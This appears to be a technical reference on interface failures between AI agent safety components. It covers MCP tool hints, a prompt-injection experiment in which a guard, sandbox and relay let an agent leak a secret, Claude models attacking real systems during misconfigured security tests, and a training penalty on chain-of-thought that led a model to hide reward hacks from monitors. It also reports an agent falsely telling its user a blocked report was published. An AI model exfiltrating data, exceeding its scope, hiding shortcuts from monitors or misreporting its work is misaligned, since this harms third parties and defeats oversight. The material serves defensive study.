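| Open-world | It deals with outside people or systems | True | Treat its output as possibly hostile |

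If the shop's refund tool has no hints, the client should ask before each refund. If a refund goes through but the confirmation gets lost, the client should not simply retry, because the customer might be paid twice. The client should also treat the tool's reply with suspicion, since the reply may contain text that an outsider wrote.

The same defaults apply when a server sets only some of the hints. The client should still treat the refund tool as destructive if its developer marks it only as idempotent. If the developer marks it only as non-destructive, the client should still assume that a repeated call is unsafe. The destructive hint is irrelevant for a tool marked as read-only, because that hint describes changes.

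Two of the four defaults are "true", but in languages such as JavaScript and Python, a condition usually treats a missing value as false. A client that asks for approval "if the tool is destructive" without first filling in the default will therefore silently skip the question for every unlabeled tool, even though the standard's default is to treat such tools as destructive.

The server and the client can interpret even a correct value differently. The maintainers note that "external" may mean anything outside a company's network or anything beyond the user's machine, depending on where the server runs. If a tool queries a database elsewhere in the company, its developer could reasonably mark the tool as closed, while a client on an employee's laptop might treat the same database as external.

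### Hints and contracts

The maintainers say that many servers provide no hints and that clients differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. A server can also mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files, so the standard requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

Developers raised this objection before the hints were adopted. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a label that couldn't be trusted. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore hints from untrusted servers. As a compromise, the standard calls every label a hint and lets each client decide how much weight to give it. Most clients trust any server the user has chosen to install.

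The maintainers now distinguish hints, which inform decisions, from contracts, which enforce them. They argue that a label that is useful only when it is true is really a contract, and that the software that grants permissions or runs the tool should enforce it. A hint should remain useful even if some servers get it wrong.

The read-only hint is a borderline case by that test. One of its main uses is to let a client skip the approval prompt, which is safe only if the label is true. The destructive hint is easier to defend as a hint, because a false warning just means the user has to answer one unnecessary question. A client could accept any hint that makes it more careful, and accept hints that make it less careful only from sources it trusts.

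*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) explains what a fuller contract would have to contain. The idempotent hint indicates that a client may repeat a call, but it supplies no identifier that would let the tool recognize the second request as a copy of the first. None of the four hints specifies how a client can find out whether an unconfirmed payment went through, or how to reverse it. A tool's developer can provide these features through the tool's own arguments, but then every client has to learn them separately for each tool.

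Labels on single tools also can't describe what an agent can do with several tools together. The maintainers cite the programmer Simon Willison's warning that data can be stolen when one agent can read private data, receives text from strangers and can send messages out. In the shop, the order lookup, customer chat and email tool could all have accurate labels and still provide that combination.

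Developers have proposed more labels, partly to let clients detect such combinations. The maintainers listed five proposals in March 2026. Two were drafts, one on trust and sensitivity and one on governance and user experience. The other three, on unsafe output, secrets and trusted tools, were at an earlier stage. An interest group that includes participants from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Cloudflare and Anthropic is reviewing the proposals. Its charter, published by the Model Context Protocol, allows it to make recommendations but not to change the standard. The group is also considering whether a tool's response should carry labels and whether labels should be able to change between calls.

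### How many tools have labels

Several 2026 measurements of how often servers provide labels differ widely. Trofimov and Novikov asked every remote server in the official MCP registry for its list of tools. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) randomly sampled 400 servers from those that users install on their own machines, and 195 of the 400 started. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) includes a smaller count.

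| Sample | Tools | Share with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trofimov and Novikov, all reachable remote servers | 98,291 | 74.0% |
| The same without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 52.8% |
| Afsar, random locally installed servers | 2,766 | 41.2% |
| *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* | 1,856 | 17.5% |

One publisher raises the highest figure considerably, because it supplies 45% of the tools in the census and sets all four hints on every one. Almost half of the other tools have no hints. A hint is also weak evidence that a developer thought about the tool, since a publisher can apply one template to thousands of tools.

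Afsar's sample supports the same conclusion. Of the 194 servers that offered any tools, 72 labeled all of them and 122 labeled none, so developers seem to decide whether to label tools once for a whole server. Afsar also found that a hand-picked set of well-known servers had noticeably better label coverage than the random sample. A client tested only with popular servers will therefore encounter more unlabeled tools in ordinary use than in testing.

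For approval prompts, the useful figure is much smaller than any in the table. Trofimov and Novikov found the destructive hint on 65.8% of tools, but most of these were also marked read-only, which makes the hint irrelevant. Only 12.9% of all tools had a destructive hint that could affect a decision, and 3.1% were actually marked as destructive. Leaving out the largest publisher hardly changes these two figures.

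### Whether clients use the labels and whether they are right

*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang et al., 2026) examined the source code of 41 popular open-source applications and developer libraries that connect to MCP servers. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive made no difference. Some still asked the user to approve tool calls, but 32 of the 41 had no approval step by default. Only OpenAI's Codex CLI used the destructive marking to decide when to ask, although VS Code skips the approval step for tools marked read-only.

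Some server developers, meanwhile, rely on the client to get the user's approval. A server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Another server, which can delete a whole database, asks the user for confirmation through the client but goes ahead if the client can't relay the question. If it were connected to an application that has no approval step and can't relay questions, such as Cline or LibreChat, it would delete the database without user confirmation.

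Yao and colleagues then paired 25 of the applications with a sample of 269 destructive tools and calculated how often a call would run without enforced human approval. Under the default settings, this happened in 60.7% of pairs. If every application followed the standard's cautious defaults and asked for approval before running any tool not marked read-only or non-destructive, the share would fall to 5.4%.

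The drawback is that users would be asked many more questions. For tools that turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairs in which the user is asked would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command, so people who answer prompts all day may not catch many dangerous commands. Better labels on harmless tools would reduce the number of questions, which gives honest developers a reason to add them.

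The remaining 5.4% is the closest available estimate of how often labels are wrong. It consists of destructive tools that are labeled read-only or non-destructive and whose servers don't ask for confirmation themselves. The researchers' search program missed many destructive tools, and including those raises the figure to at least 10.6%. A client that skipped confirmation only for tools labeled read-only would catch some of these, but it would prompt users even more often.

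Some of these labels may be honest, because the researchers and the standard's maintainers define "destructive" differently. The maintainers contrast destructive changes with additive ones, while Yao and colleagues count as destructive any tool that can irreversibly delete data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. A refund adds a payment and deletes nothing, so the shop's developer could mark the refund tool as non-destructive in good faith, but the researchers would count the label as wrong. The sorting also had some errors. Language models did most of it, and two people who checked a sample disagreed with the models' classifications for 5 of the 56 tools they were sure about. In all five cases, the models had classified an action as destructive that the people considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project.

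Yao and colleagues read the servers' code without running it, and Trofimov and Novikov collected labels without calling any tools. A direct test would call each tool in a disposable environment and record what it changed. The written descriptions that models use to choose tools can be inaccurate too. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that clients disable a tool, or rank it lower, once its behavior differs from its declared behavior. To do that, a client has to observe what the tool does rather than rely on its hints or description.

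## A guard, a sandbox and a relay that together released a secret

Two components can read every field of a request the same way and still apply an approval of it to different things. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, built such a case from a guard, a sandbox and a relay. They judged the outcome by which data arrived and which files changed.

In the main example, a coding agent has to send a status report to an approved service. Its sandbox has no network access, so a relay outside the sandbox sends the agent's requests if a guard approves them. An attacker has planted an instruction in a document that the agent reads, telling it to send the project's settings file, which contains a secret, to the same service. The guard approves the request because the service is on its list of permitted destinations, and the relay delivers the request with the secret in it.

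The guard's approval meant that the agent could contact this service, but the relay treated it as permission to send this particular request. One "allow" granted two permissions, as with the allow rule that switched off Codex's sandbox. Singh and Srinivasa write that "destination authorization is not payload authorization", where the payload is the contents of the request.

In the main experiments, the guard is a short list of fixed rules about tool calls, not a guard model. The relay, which Singh and Srinivasa call a host mediator, is their own software, so the leak is not a flaw in any product.

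### What the guard and the sandbox can each check

The guard and the sandbox have different information about the same action:

| Action | Available to the guard | Available to the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | The path in the tool call | The file that the path leads to |
| Write a file | The path in the tool call | Whether that location is writable |
| Send a web request | The service's name and the contents | The network destination |
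| Run a shell command | The command's text | The files and network within the command's reach |

The sandbox has better information about files than the guard does. In a separate set of 72 runs, one attack tried to write to a protected file through an alias, a second name that leads to the same file. The guard's rule compared only the name, so the file changed in both runs that relied on the guard alone. In every configuration with the sandbox, the operating system blocked the write.

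For web requests, the guard has better information because it receives the contents, but its rule didn't use them. The relay's deliveries don't pass through the sandbox, and the basic relay had no rule of its own. The secret's destination was therefore the only thing checked.

### Harm and useful work in five configurations

Singh and Srinivasa ran two main sets of experiments. The pilot had seven attack tasks and four benign ones, and the larger set had 18 and 12. Each task ran twice in each of five configurations, which made 110 runs in the pilot and 300 in the larger set.

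Every run had a new fake secret and two local web services, one approved and one not. A run counted as harmful if the secret reached either service, if any request reached the unapproved one, or if the agent added or changed a protected file. Singh and Srinivasa determined this from saved files and the requests the services received, not from the controls' logs, which could be misleading because the harness labeled its own refusals as the sandbox's.

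| Configuration | Harmful attack runs, pilot | Benign runs completed, pilot | Harmful attack runs, larger set | Benign runs completed, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard only | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Restrictive sandbox only | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and relay | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
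| The same with a content check | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox alone had no harmful runs, but it also prevented every upload. Both of its pilot failures were on the one benign task that needed the network. In the larger set, all 12 benign runs that needed the network failed, and the other 12 succeeded. The completion rates of 75% in the pilot and 50% in the larger set therefore mostly reflect how many upload tasks the researchers wrote. An operator could estimate the loss better by measuring how much of their own agent's work needs the network.

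The relay restored every upload, but it also delivered the secret in two pilot runs and four runs of the larger set, the same numbers as with the guard alone. The sandbox still had some value, because the guard alone allowed two changes to protected files in the larger set and the full combination allowed none.

I think this is both a weak rule and an interface failure. The guard leaks on its own, which Singh and Srinivasa call a gap in the policy's coverage, and a rule that inspected the contents could have closed that gap without any change to the relay. But the sandbox had kept the weak rule harmless until the relay was added. An operator who knows that the sandbox has no network access could easily assume that the agent can't send a secret anywhere.

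A user would have had little reason to suspect a leak. In the pilot, the agent passed the test for its legitimate task in all 70 attack runs, including the 11 harmful ones. But some of these tests were very easy. In the pilot task where the secret went to the approved service, the agent passed if a status file wasn't empty, and the file had text in it from the start.

In the larger set, the agent passed that test in 29 of 36 attack runs without controls and in 23 to 26 with them. Some of the tasks counted as complete only if the agent changed a protected file, so a control that worked correctly lowered the score.

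### How much the counts can establish

All these runs used one local model with about 8 billion parameters. Singh and Srinivasa wrote the tasks and attacks themselves, had already used them in earlier experiments, and didn't adapt the attacks to the defenses. Half of the pilot's attack runs did no harm even without controls, so the sandbox's score of zero doesn't mean it stopped 14 attacks.

If a control lets through none of *n* independent attacks, the highest true success rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is

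1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This gives limits of 19% for 14 runs and 8% for 36. But the two runs of each task are far from independent, because they share the same files and instructions and the model's randomness setting was zero. Counting each task once raises the limits to 35% for the pilot's seven attack tasks and 15% for the larger set's 18. Even these limits apply only to attacks like the ones the researchers wrote.

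The small numbers seriously limit any claim that one of the defenses is safe. They matter much less for the main finding, because one delivered secret is enough to show that an approved destination can receive forbidden contents, and both sets had at least one.

### Sandboxes that filter by destination

Two products for coding agents also filter network traffic by destination only. In Claude Code's sandbox, commands reach the network through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox and checks the requested hostname against a list. By default the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, and an experimental option that does decrypt it adds no content filtering. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let an agent send data out.

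The sandbox in Docker's *Network policies* is closer to the guard in the experiments. Its proxy decrypts most web traffic by default, partly to add login credentials, but its filter doesn't inspect the contents. Docker tells users to allow only domains they trust with their data.

Under that advice, approving a destination does mean approving whatever the agent sends there. This clear contract avoids the ambiguity between the guard and the relay, but it requires the user to trust each domain on the list with everything the agent can read. Few developers who allow a code-hosting site so their agent can download a library have considered that they are also trusting the site with all that data.

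### Checking the contents for known secrets

In the fifth configuration, the relay checks the contents of requests as well as their destinations. At the start of a run, the software stores the lines of the sensitive file, except comments and very short lines. It refuses any request that contains one of the stored lines in full, wherever the request is going.

In the pilot, this check stopped both leaks and allowed all the benign uploads. In the larger set, the secret got through twice, both times on the same task, because the agent sent it in a form that contained no complete stored line. The planted instruction didn't specify that form, and the agent chose it with no sign of trying to evade the check. An attacker might get past such a check without knowing that it exists. Two earlier rounds of the larger set each had one such leak in 36 similar attack runs, so the exact rate is uncertain.

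The 72-run study tested a more heavily altered form of the secret, and the content check missed it in both attack runs. The study also tested a rule that ignores contents and refuses all web requests and shell commands once the agent has read the sensitive file. No secret got out under this rule, but it also blocked harmless work. In one benign task, the agent had to read the sensitive file and then publish a report based on a public one. The rule refused all five of the agent's upload attempts and five shell commands, at least four of which only processed the public file. Both runs of that task ended at the ten-step limit.

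The researchers' measurements had a weakness similar to that of the content check. Their detector searched the delivered requests for a fixed set of forms of the secret and found five disclosures in the 72-run study. A later analysis recovered the secret from three more requests, two of them from runs with only the guard, which raised the number of harmful runs in that group from two of six to four of six. A search for known forms of a secret can miss other forms, whether the search is part of a defense or part of the test of that defense. If both search for the same forms, the test will tend to confirm that the defense works.

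### A scanner and a judge in place of the simple guard

Singh and Srinivasa ran 80 further tests with two existing products to find out whether a more capable guard would catch the secret. NVIDIA's OpenShell is an open-source program for running agents in sandboxes. SafeAgents sits between the agent and its model and can remove a proposed tool call before the agent receives it. It blocks a call directly if its scanner finds a serious problem, and it can pass a call with lesser problems to a judge, a language model that decides whether to block it. If the scanner finds nothing, the judge never receives the call.

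The tests covered six attack tasks and two benign ones. Twelve attack runs have no score because the judge's replies were unreadable. The last column gives the lowest and highest possible numbers of harmful runs out of 12, depending on how many of the unscored runs were harmful.

| Configuration | Harmful runs among those scored | Benign runs completed | Possible harmful runs out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
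| Neither restriction | 10 of 12 | 4 of 4 | 10 |
| SafeAgents | 4 of 8 | 4 of 4 | 4 to 8 |
| OpenShell | 0 of 12 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Both, without the relay | 0 of 9 | 2 of 4 | 0 to 3 |
| Both, with the relay | 2 of 7 | 4 of 4 | 2 to 7 |

The ranges for SafeAgents alone and for both products with the relay overlap too much to rank the two setups, but the individual leaks are clearer evidence. On one attack task, SafeAgents approved a request containing the whole settings file in an altered form, and the relay delivered it in both runs. The judge never received those requests, so its unreadable replies did not cause the leaks. Without the relay, OpenShell blocked both the secret and the status report the agent was supposed to send.

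In the unscored runs, SafeAgents failed closed, blocking the calls the judge couldn't decide. So the true number of harmful runs is probably nearer the lower end of each range, although an agent could have tried something else later in the same run. Singh and Srinivasa were right not to count these blocks as successful judgments.

They later gave the judge all 18 calls that had reached it and saved the replies. With the original limit of 256 tokens, the same 12 replies failed because the model used all its tokens before completing a verdict. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, all 18 replies were readable, and all were decisions to block. The original replies no longer exist, so the explanation isn't certain, but the evidence fits well with a limit that was too low for a model that reasons before answering. The replay included no benign calls, so it doesn't show whether the judge would block those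 too.

The scanner also returned "unknown" for 3,654 of its 29,868 individual assessments, or about 12%. Singh and Srinivasa do not count these as errors or as evidence of safety.

### An exact contract and a normalized one

Singh and Srinivasa then gave the relay a contract that specified permitted contents instead of forbidden ones. It allowed one service, one address on that service and four exact texts. Each text was a fixed status message, with or without an attachment made from a public file and with or without a final line break. The attack task asked the agent to make the attachment from the secret settings file instead.

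They tested this on one attack task and its benign counterpart, with both SafeAgents and OpenShell active. They later tested a revised contract in a separate set of four runs.

| What the relay allows | Attacks that released the secret | Harmless uploads delivered |
|---|---|---|
| No relay | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Any request that the guard approves | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Four exact texts | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
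| The same texts after normalization | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The exact contract blocked both attacks, but it also rejected both harmless uploads, even though their attachments were correct. The contract required an actual line break before the attachment, but the agent had written the line break as two visible characters, a common notation in programming. The agent had copied this notation from the project's instructions.

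On these runs, the exact contract did no better than having no relay, because no request from the agent ever satisfied it. Its success against the attacks is therefore weak evidence that it could distinguish a secret from a public file. The revised contract provides that evidence. It first normalizes the request, which means converting different ways of writing the same thing into one form. For a request with contents *b*, let N(*b*) be the normalized contents, *m* the fixed status message and *T* the public file. Singh and Srinivasa prove that the relay allows a request to the permitted address if and only if

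N(*b*) = *m*, or N(*b*) = *m* followed by an attachment that converts back to exactly *T*

The proof checks each branch of the program and confirms that every other request ends in a refusal. In the four runs, both harmless uploads passed. Both attacks failed because their attachments converted back to something other than the public file, so the refusals were no longer due to formatting.

Singh and Srinivasa designed the revised contract after examining the failures of the exact one, and tested it on the same pair of tasks. In an earlier attempt, one harmless run reached the step limit before the agent tried to publish anything. The contract works only because the permitted message never changes. If the agent had to send the shop's accountants a daily refund report, the totals and customer notes would differ every day, so nobody could list the permitted texts in advance. The relay could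 still check that a total is a number, but a free-text note could contain almost anything.

### The confused deputy and complete mediation

Singh and Srinivasa connect the leak to two older ideas in computer security. The first comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time in the 1970s. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that translates other programs) that had permission to write in its own system folder to record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote it.

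A confused deputy is a program that holds authority from more than one source and uses the wrong authority for a request. The compiler had permission to write in its folder so that it could record the statistics, but it used that permission to carry out the user's request. Hardy points out that the compiler "had no way of expressing" which authority to use. Similarly, the relay's network access came from the operator, while the contents of the request came from the agent and, through the planted instruction, from an attacker.

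Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that both identifies an object and grants permission to use it. The user would have given the compiler a capability for the output file, and no user could have supplied one for the billing file. Capabilities would help less with the relay. The agent was allowed to read the settings file and had a legitimate reason to contact the approved service, and a capability to send requests to that service would not limit what they contained. The permission would have to cover the combination of data and destination, such as sending this public file to this service, which is close to what the contract specified.

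The second idea is complete mediation, which Saltzer and Schroeder described in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) as the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". The guard checked every access to the service, but no component checked whether the agent could release the secret, so whether the relay broke the rule depends on which of the two counts as the object. Saltzer and Schroeder also advise skepticism toward designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. The relay did something similar when it treated the guard's approval of the destination as approval of the contents.

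Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend listing what a system permits instead of what it forbids. As with the policies that Cedar skips, a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions may let something through unnoticed. This helps explain why the content check, which listed forbidden lines, released a secret, and why the exact contract, which listed permitted texts, blocked harmless reports.

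With an AI agent, however, people may not notice a wrongful refusal either. After each of the exact contract's four refusals, the agent told the user that it had published the report and did not try again. A user who read only the agent's summary would not have learned that the harmless reports never arrived.

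## Test and training systems whose assumptions did not match the model's situation

Suppose the online shop tests its agent on a copy of the payment service and tells the agent that no real money can move. If an engineer connects the test to the live service by mistake, the agent could pay out thousands of dollars while following its instructions. No component checks that the prompt and the network settings describe the same environment.

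Anthropic had an accident of this kind in 2026. Google reported a different one, in which a training penalty affected text that safety monitors rely on. This reference classifies both as interface failures, though neither company describes its accident that way. The classification is looser than in the software cases because each accident began with an ordinary mistake in setting up a component. The harm then depended on how a model responded to a statement or training signal that didn't mean what its designers assumed.

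### "No internet access" on an open network

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during security tests. An outside firm, Irregular, built the tests as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and has to retrieve hidden information from a target machine. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of Anthropic's released products, as is standard in such tests.

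The prompts stated that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but didn't list which systems were in scope or limit where a model could search. But a misconfiguration gave the network access to the open internet. According to Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither firm knew this.

The prompts did not list permitted targets or otherwise limit what the model could target. Such a list may seem unnecessary on a sealed network, where everything the model can reach belongs to the exercise, but once the network was open, the model could also reach systems outside the exercise.

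| Model | What it concluded about the outside systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | They were part of a simulated internet | The session timed out while the model was preparing a second attack |
| Internal research model | They were a replica of the internet, with targets meant for other competitors | The model recognized a real company and stopped attacking it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | They were real but part of the exercise | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model lost access |
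| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | They were part of the exercise | The model used up its token budget |

Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target, downloading user data and deleting a user's account.

In a second case, the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognized that it couldn't finish, and used a command to abort the task. The command didn't work because the harness was misconfigured, and the model tried to give up seven more times before the run ended.

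### Evidence that the models explained away

Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. It found real web domains, and security companies' scanners installed its package. But it took the scanners for scripted actors in the exercise and treated the systems' 2026 date as a sign that the environment was staged.

Anthropic's researchers later showed each tool result from the run separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly labeled only about 1% as real. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address whether the other 27% were real.

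This comparison probably overstates the bias, because the fresh copies hadn't read the prompt. A model told that its internet is simulated has some reason to interpret a realistic web page differently. Suppose the prompt justifies odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of a simulation, and each independent sign of reality is three times as likely on the real internet. Seven such signs would make the real internet more likely, since 3⁷ is 2,187. But a perfect replica would produce the same signs, so a model that assumes one has no reason to change its mind, however many it finds. The internal research model reached nearly that conclusion after about 50,000 tokens on the question.

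Experiments with edited transcripts are stronger evidence of a problem. The researchers replayed Mythos 5's run from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package, and added signs that the environment was real. The model then said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45%, the same share as without the added signs. It abandoned its original route to publication only when the tool output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of replays.

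Opus 4.7 already accepted that its target was real, and evidence about authorization affected its behavior much more than further evidence that the target was real. It acted against the company's system in about 69% of unedited replays and in 67% after the researchers added a record showing a long-established business. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read data. An operator's note prohibiting access reduced the rate to zero.

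### Misaligned behavior and a failed test setup

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". In its September assessment, it judged the behavior misaligned, citing biased reasoning about the evidence and recklessness in pursuing the task. It also conceded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It still called the configuration error the proximate cause and said that the incidents would not have happened on an isolated network.

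Outside accounts also give both explanations. TechSpot reports that Anthropic admitted to a "failure of operational security" and acknowledged that its models are not "perfectly aligned". McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security firm Sophos, puts more weight on containment.

Both explanations can be true because the harm required both an open network and a model that kept going after it found signs of real systems. The setup can't be the whole explanation, since models respond differently to similar conditions. In 150 runs of a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82%. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. They did this only when they said the environment was simulated, which was correct in this test, so the result may not predict their behavior on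 a real network.

The charge of recklessness also doesn't depend on whether Mythos 5 sincerely believed it was in a simulation. In one replay, it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real, then lowered this to 1 or 2% when the researchers asked why it was going ahead anyway. I think even a 2% chance of attacking strangers is far too high for a practice exercise.

Some of the behavior that looks like persistence may have come from the harness, whose broken abort command left the model no way to end the task. When the researchers gave the internal research model a working way to quit without penalty, it always did so within four turns of finding that its original target was gone.

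### Reasoning that misled one monitor and informed another

Many safety monitors read a model's written reasoning, the text it produces before it acts or answers. Anthropic tested one such monitor on the incidents, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's claims that everything was simulated led the monitor to treat the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

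Claude Code's guard model, which doesn't receive the agent's prose, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic suggests that the internal research model's run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise, and the guard's instructions were not to block intended exercise activities. The guard may have made the same mistake as the internal research model about what the exercise included.

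Hiding the reasoning from every monitor would create a different gap. The monitor would have caught the internal research model's attack, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused. An operator could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and investigate whenever either version raises a flag. This would produce more false alarms, and it would depend on the model continuing to write down what it is doing, which training can change.

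### A training penalty on the text that monitors read

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Models sometimes find shortcuts, called reward hacks, that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. For example, a coding model might make a test pass without fixing the program. Developers can penalize shortcuts that the grader detects.

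They can also use a separate monitor to look for shortcuts in the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) notes that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The monitor relied on this reasoning as an honest record of what the model was doing, while the grader treated the same text as behavior to correct. The model could reduce the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

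*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's safety report on its model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). During training, the model's open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, 100 shortcuts at the start of training would correspond to 126 at the end:

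| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. Developers who tracked only the words used in the reasoning would have recorded a large improvement even though the behavior got worse. A monitor that read the reasoning could have found most of the shortcuts but would have missed more than a third.

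Google concludes that it should not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. In a comparison run that supports this conclusion, Google hid the reasoning from the grader, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant throughout training. The run with the penalty was small and was not part of any production model's training, so the percentages may differ in full-scale training.

OpenAI had found the same effect in a deliberate experiment. Its March 2025 study, *CoT Monitoring*, reports that adding a reasoning monitor to the training reward produced more capable and better-behaved agents when training pressure was low. Under too much pressure, the agents kept taking shortcuts but hid their intent.

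Other companies have made Google's mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that graders could see the reasoning during some of the training of recent OpenAI models, and that Anthropic had similar accidents. OpenAI presented evidence that its accidents had not made the models harder to monitor, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, so exposing the reasoning to a grader doesn't always do the damage Google found.

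Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that if developers use an affected model's reasoning to start training its successor, the successor could partly inherit the habit of hiding things.

### Natural language as an interface

The sentence "you have no internet access" can serve as a description (connections will fail), a prohibition (don't use the internet) or grounds for an inference (anything you can reach must be part of the exercise). The inference holds only if the description is true, and a model can't confirm that from the text alone. The models received exactly the text that Anthropic's staff had sent and understood the words, so a stricter decoder wouldn't remove the ambiguity. In the tool protocol library, by contrast, the maintainers could restore agreement by making the decoder reject every field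 name except the official one.

Software would treat these meanings separately. A sandbox setting that denies network access makes connections fail, and a list of permitted hosts defines the scope. Neither depends on a model drawing the right conclusion. The prompt and the settings can still be inconsistent, so someone has to check that an environment matches its description.

A written instruction can also lose its effect during a run. Anthropic's researchers added a reminder to Mythos 5's transcript that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and counted how often the model then stopped.

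| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

A firewall rule would have applied equally to the first and last of the nearly 1,900 actions. In July, Anthropic had suggested that a clear statement of scope in the prompt would probably have kept Claude off the internet. That may still be right, since the researchers inserted their reminders after the model had settled on a course of action. But the replays are a reason not to rely on such a statement alone in a long run.

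Training can also affect how a model interprets its instructions. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, considers an agent that earns a reward for completing a mission and pays a penalty when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. Let *G* be the extra reward from breaking a rule, *d* the probability of detection and *F* the penalty. Training then favors breaking the rule when

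*G* > *d* × *F*

Baum argues that an agent trained this way can come to treat safety rules as obstacles instead of evidence of what people want. Further training may also teach it to lower *d* by evading the monitor. In Google's run, leaving shortcuts out of the reasoning would have lowered *d*. By contrast, developers can correct a program that misreads a field name without teaching it to evade the correction, because the program gains nothing from the error.

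Anthropic's findings only partly fit this account. Its researchers found mild forms of biased reasoning in training, such as arguing that a shortcut was technically allowed, but these didn't become more common as training went on. They also trained a version of Mythos 5 on more exercises that reward stopping at legitimate limits. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, it averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

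Baum expects alignment training to have some effect but doubts that it will carry over to ordinary tasks, because a model that can tell alignment exercises from those tasks may learn to follow the rules only in the exercises. Anthropic measured the improvement in simulated scenarios, so its result can't settle whether the training carries over. Many of Anthropic's ordinary training environments are also simulations, and the company thinks this may have biased its models toward assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure.

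## How to specify the contract between safety components

In most of these cases, nobody had written down what a message meant for every component that used it. An interface contract records this before anyone connects the components. It must specify the form and meaning of each message, the possible answers, the response to each kind of failure, and the exact action that an approval permits.

### One way to write each message

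A contract can start by requiring components to reject any message with a repeated field. I-JSON, a restricted version of JSON, already forbids repeated fields. Bray (2015), *The I-JSON Message Format*, defines two names as the same if they match once a program decodes any escaped characters, so a sender can't evade the ban by writing one letter of the name in a different notation.

The ban doesn't help with "amount" and "total", because they are different names. To handle them, the contract needs a complete list of permitted fields, and every component must reject a message that contains any other field. The drawback, as with the strict gateway rule for the MCP library, is that nobody can add a field to one component without first updating the others.

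Two messages with identical fields can still differ in spacing, field order or number format. A canonical form removes these differences. *RFC 8785* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman) defines one for JSON. A program that follows it drops optional spaces, sorts the fields by name, and writes every number and string in one fixed way. Two programs that start from the same data then produce the same bytes and therefore the same hash.

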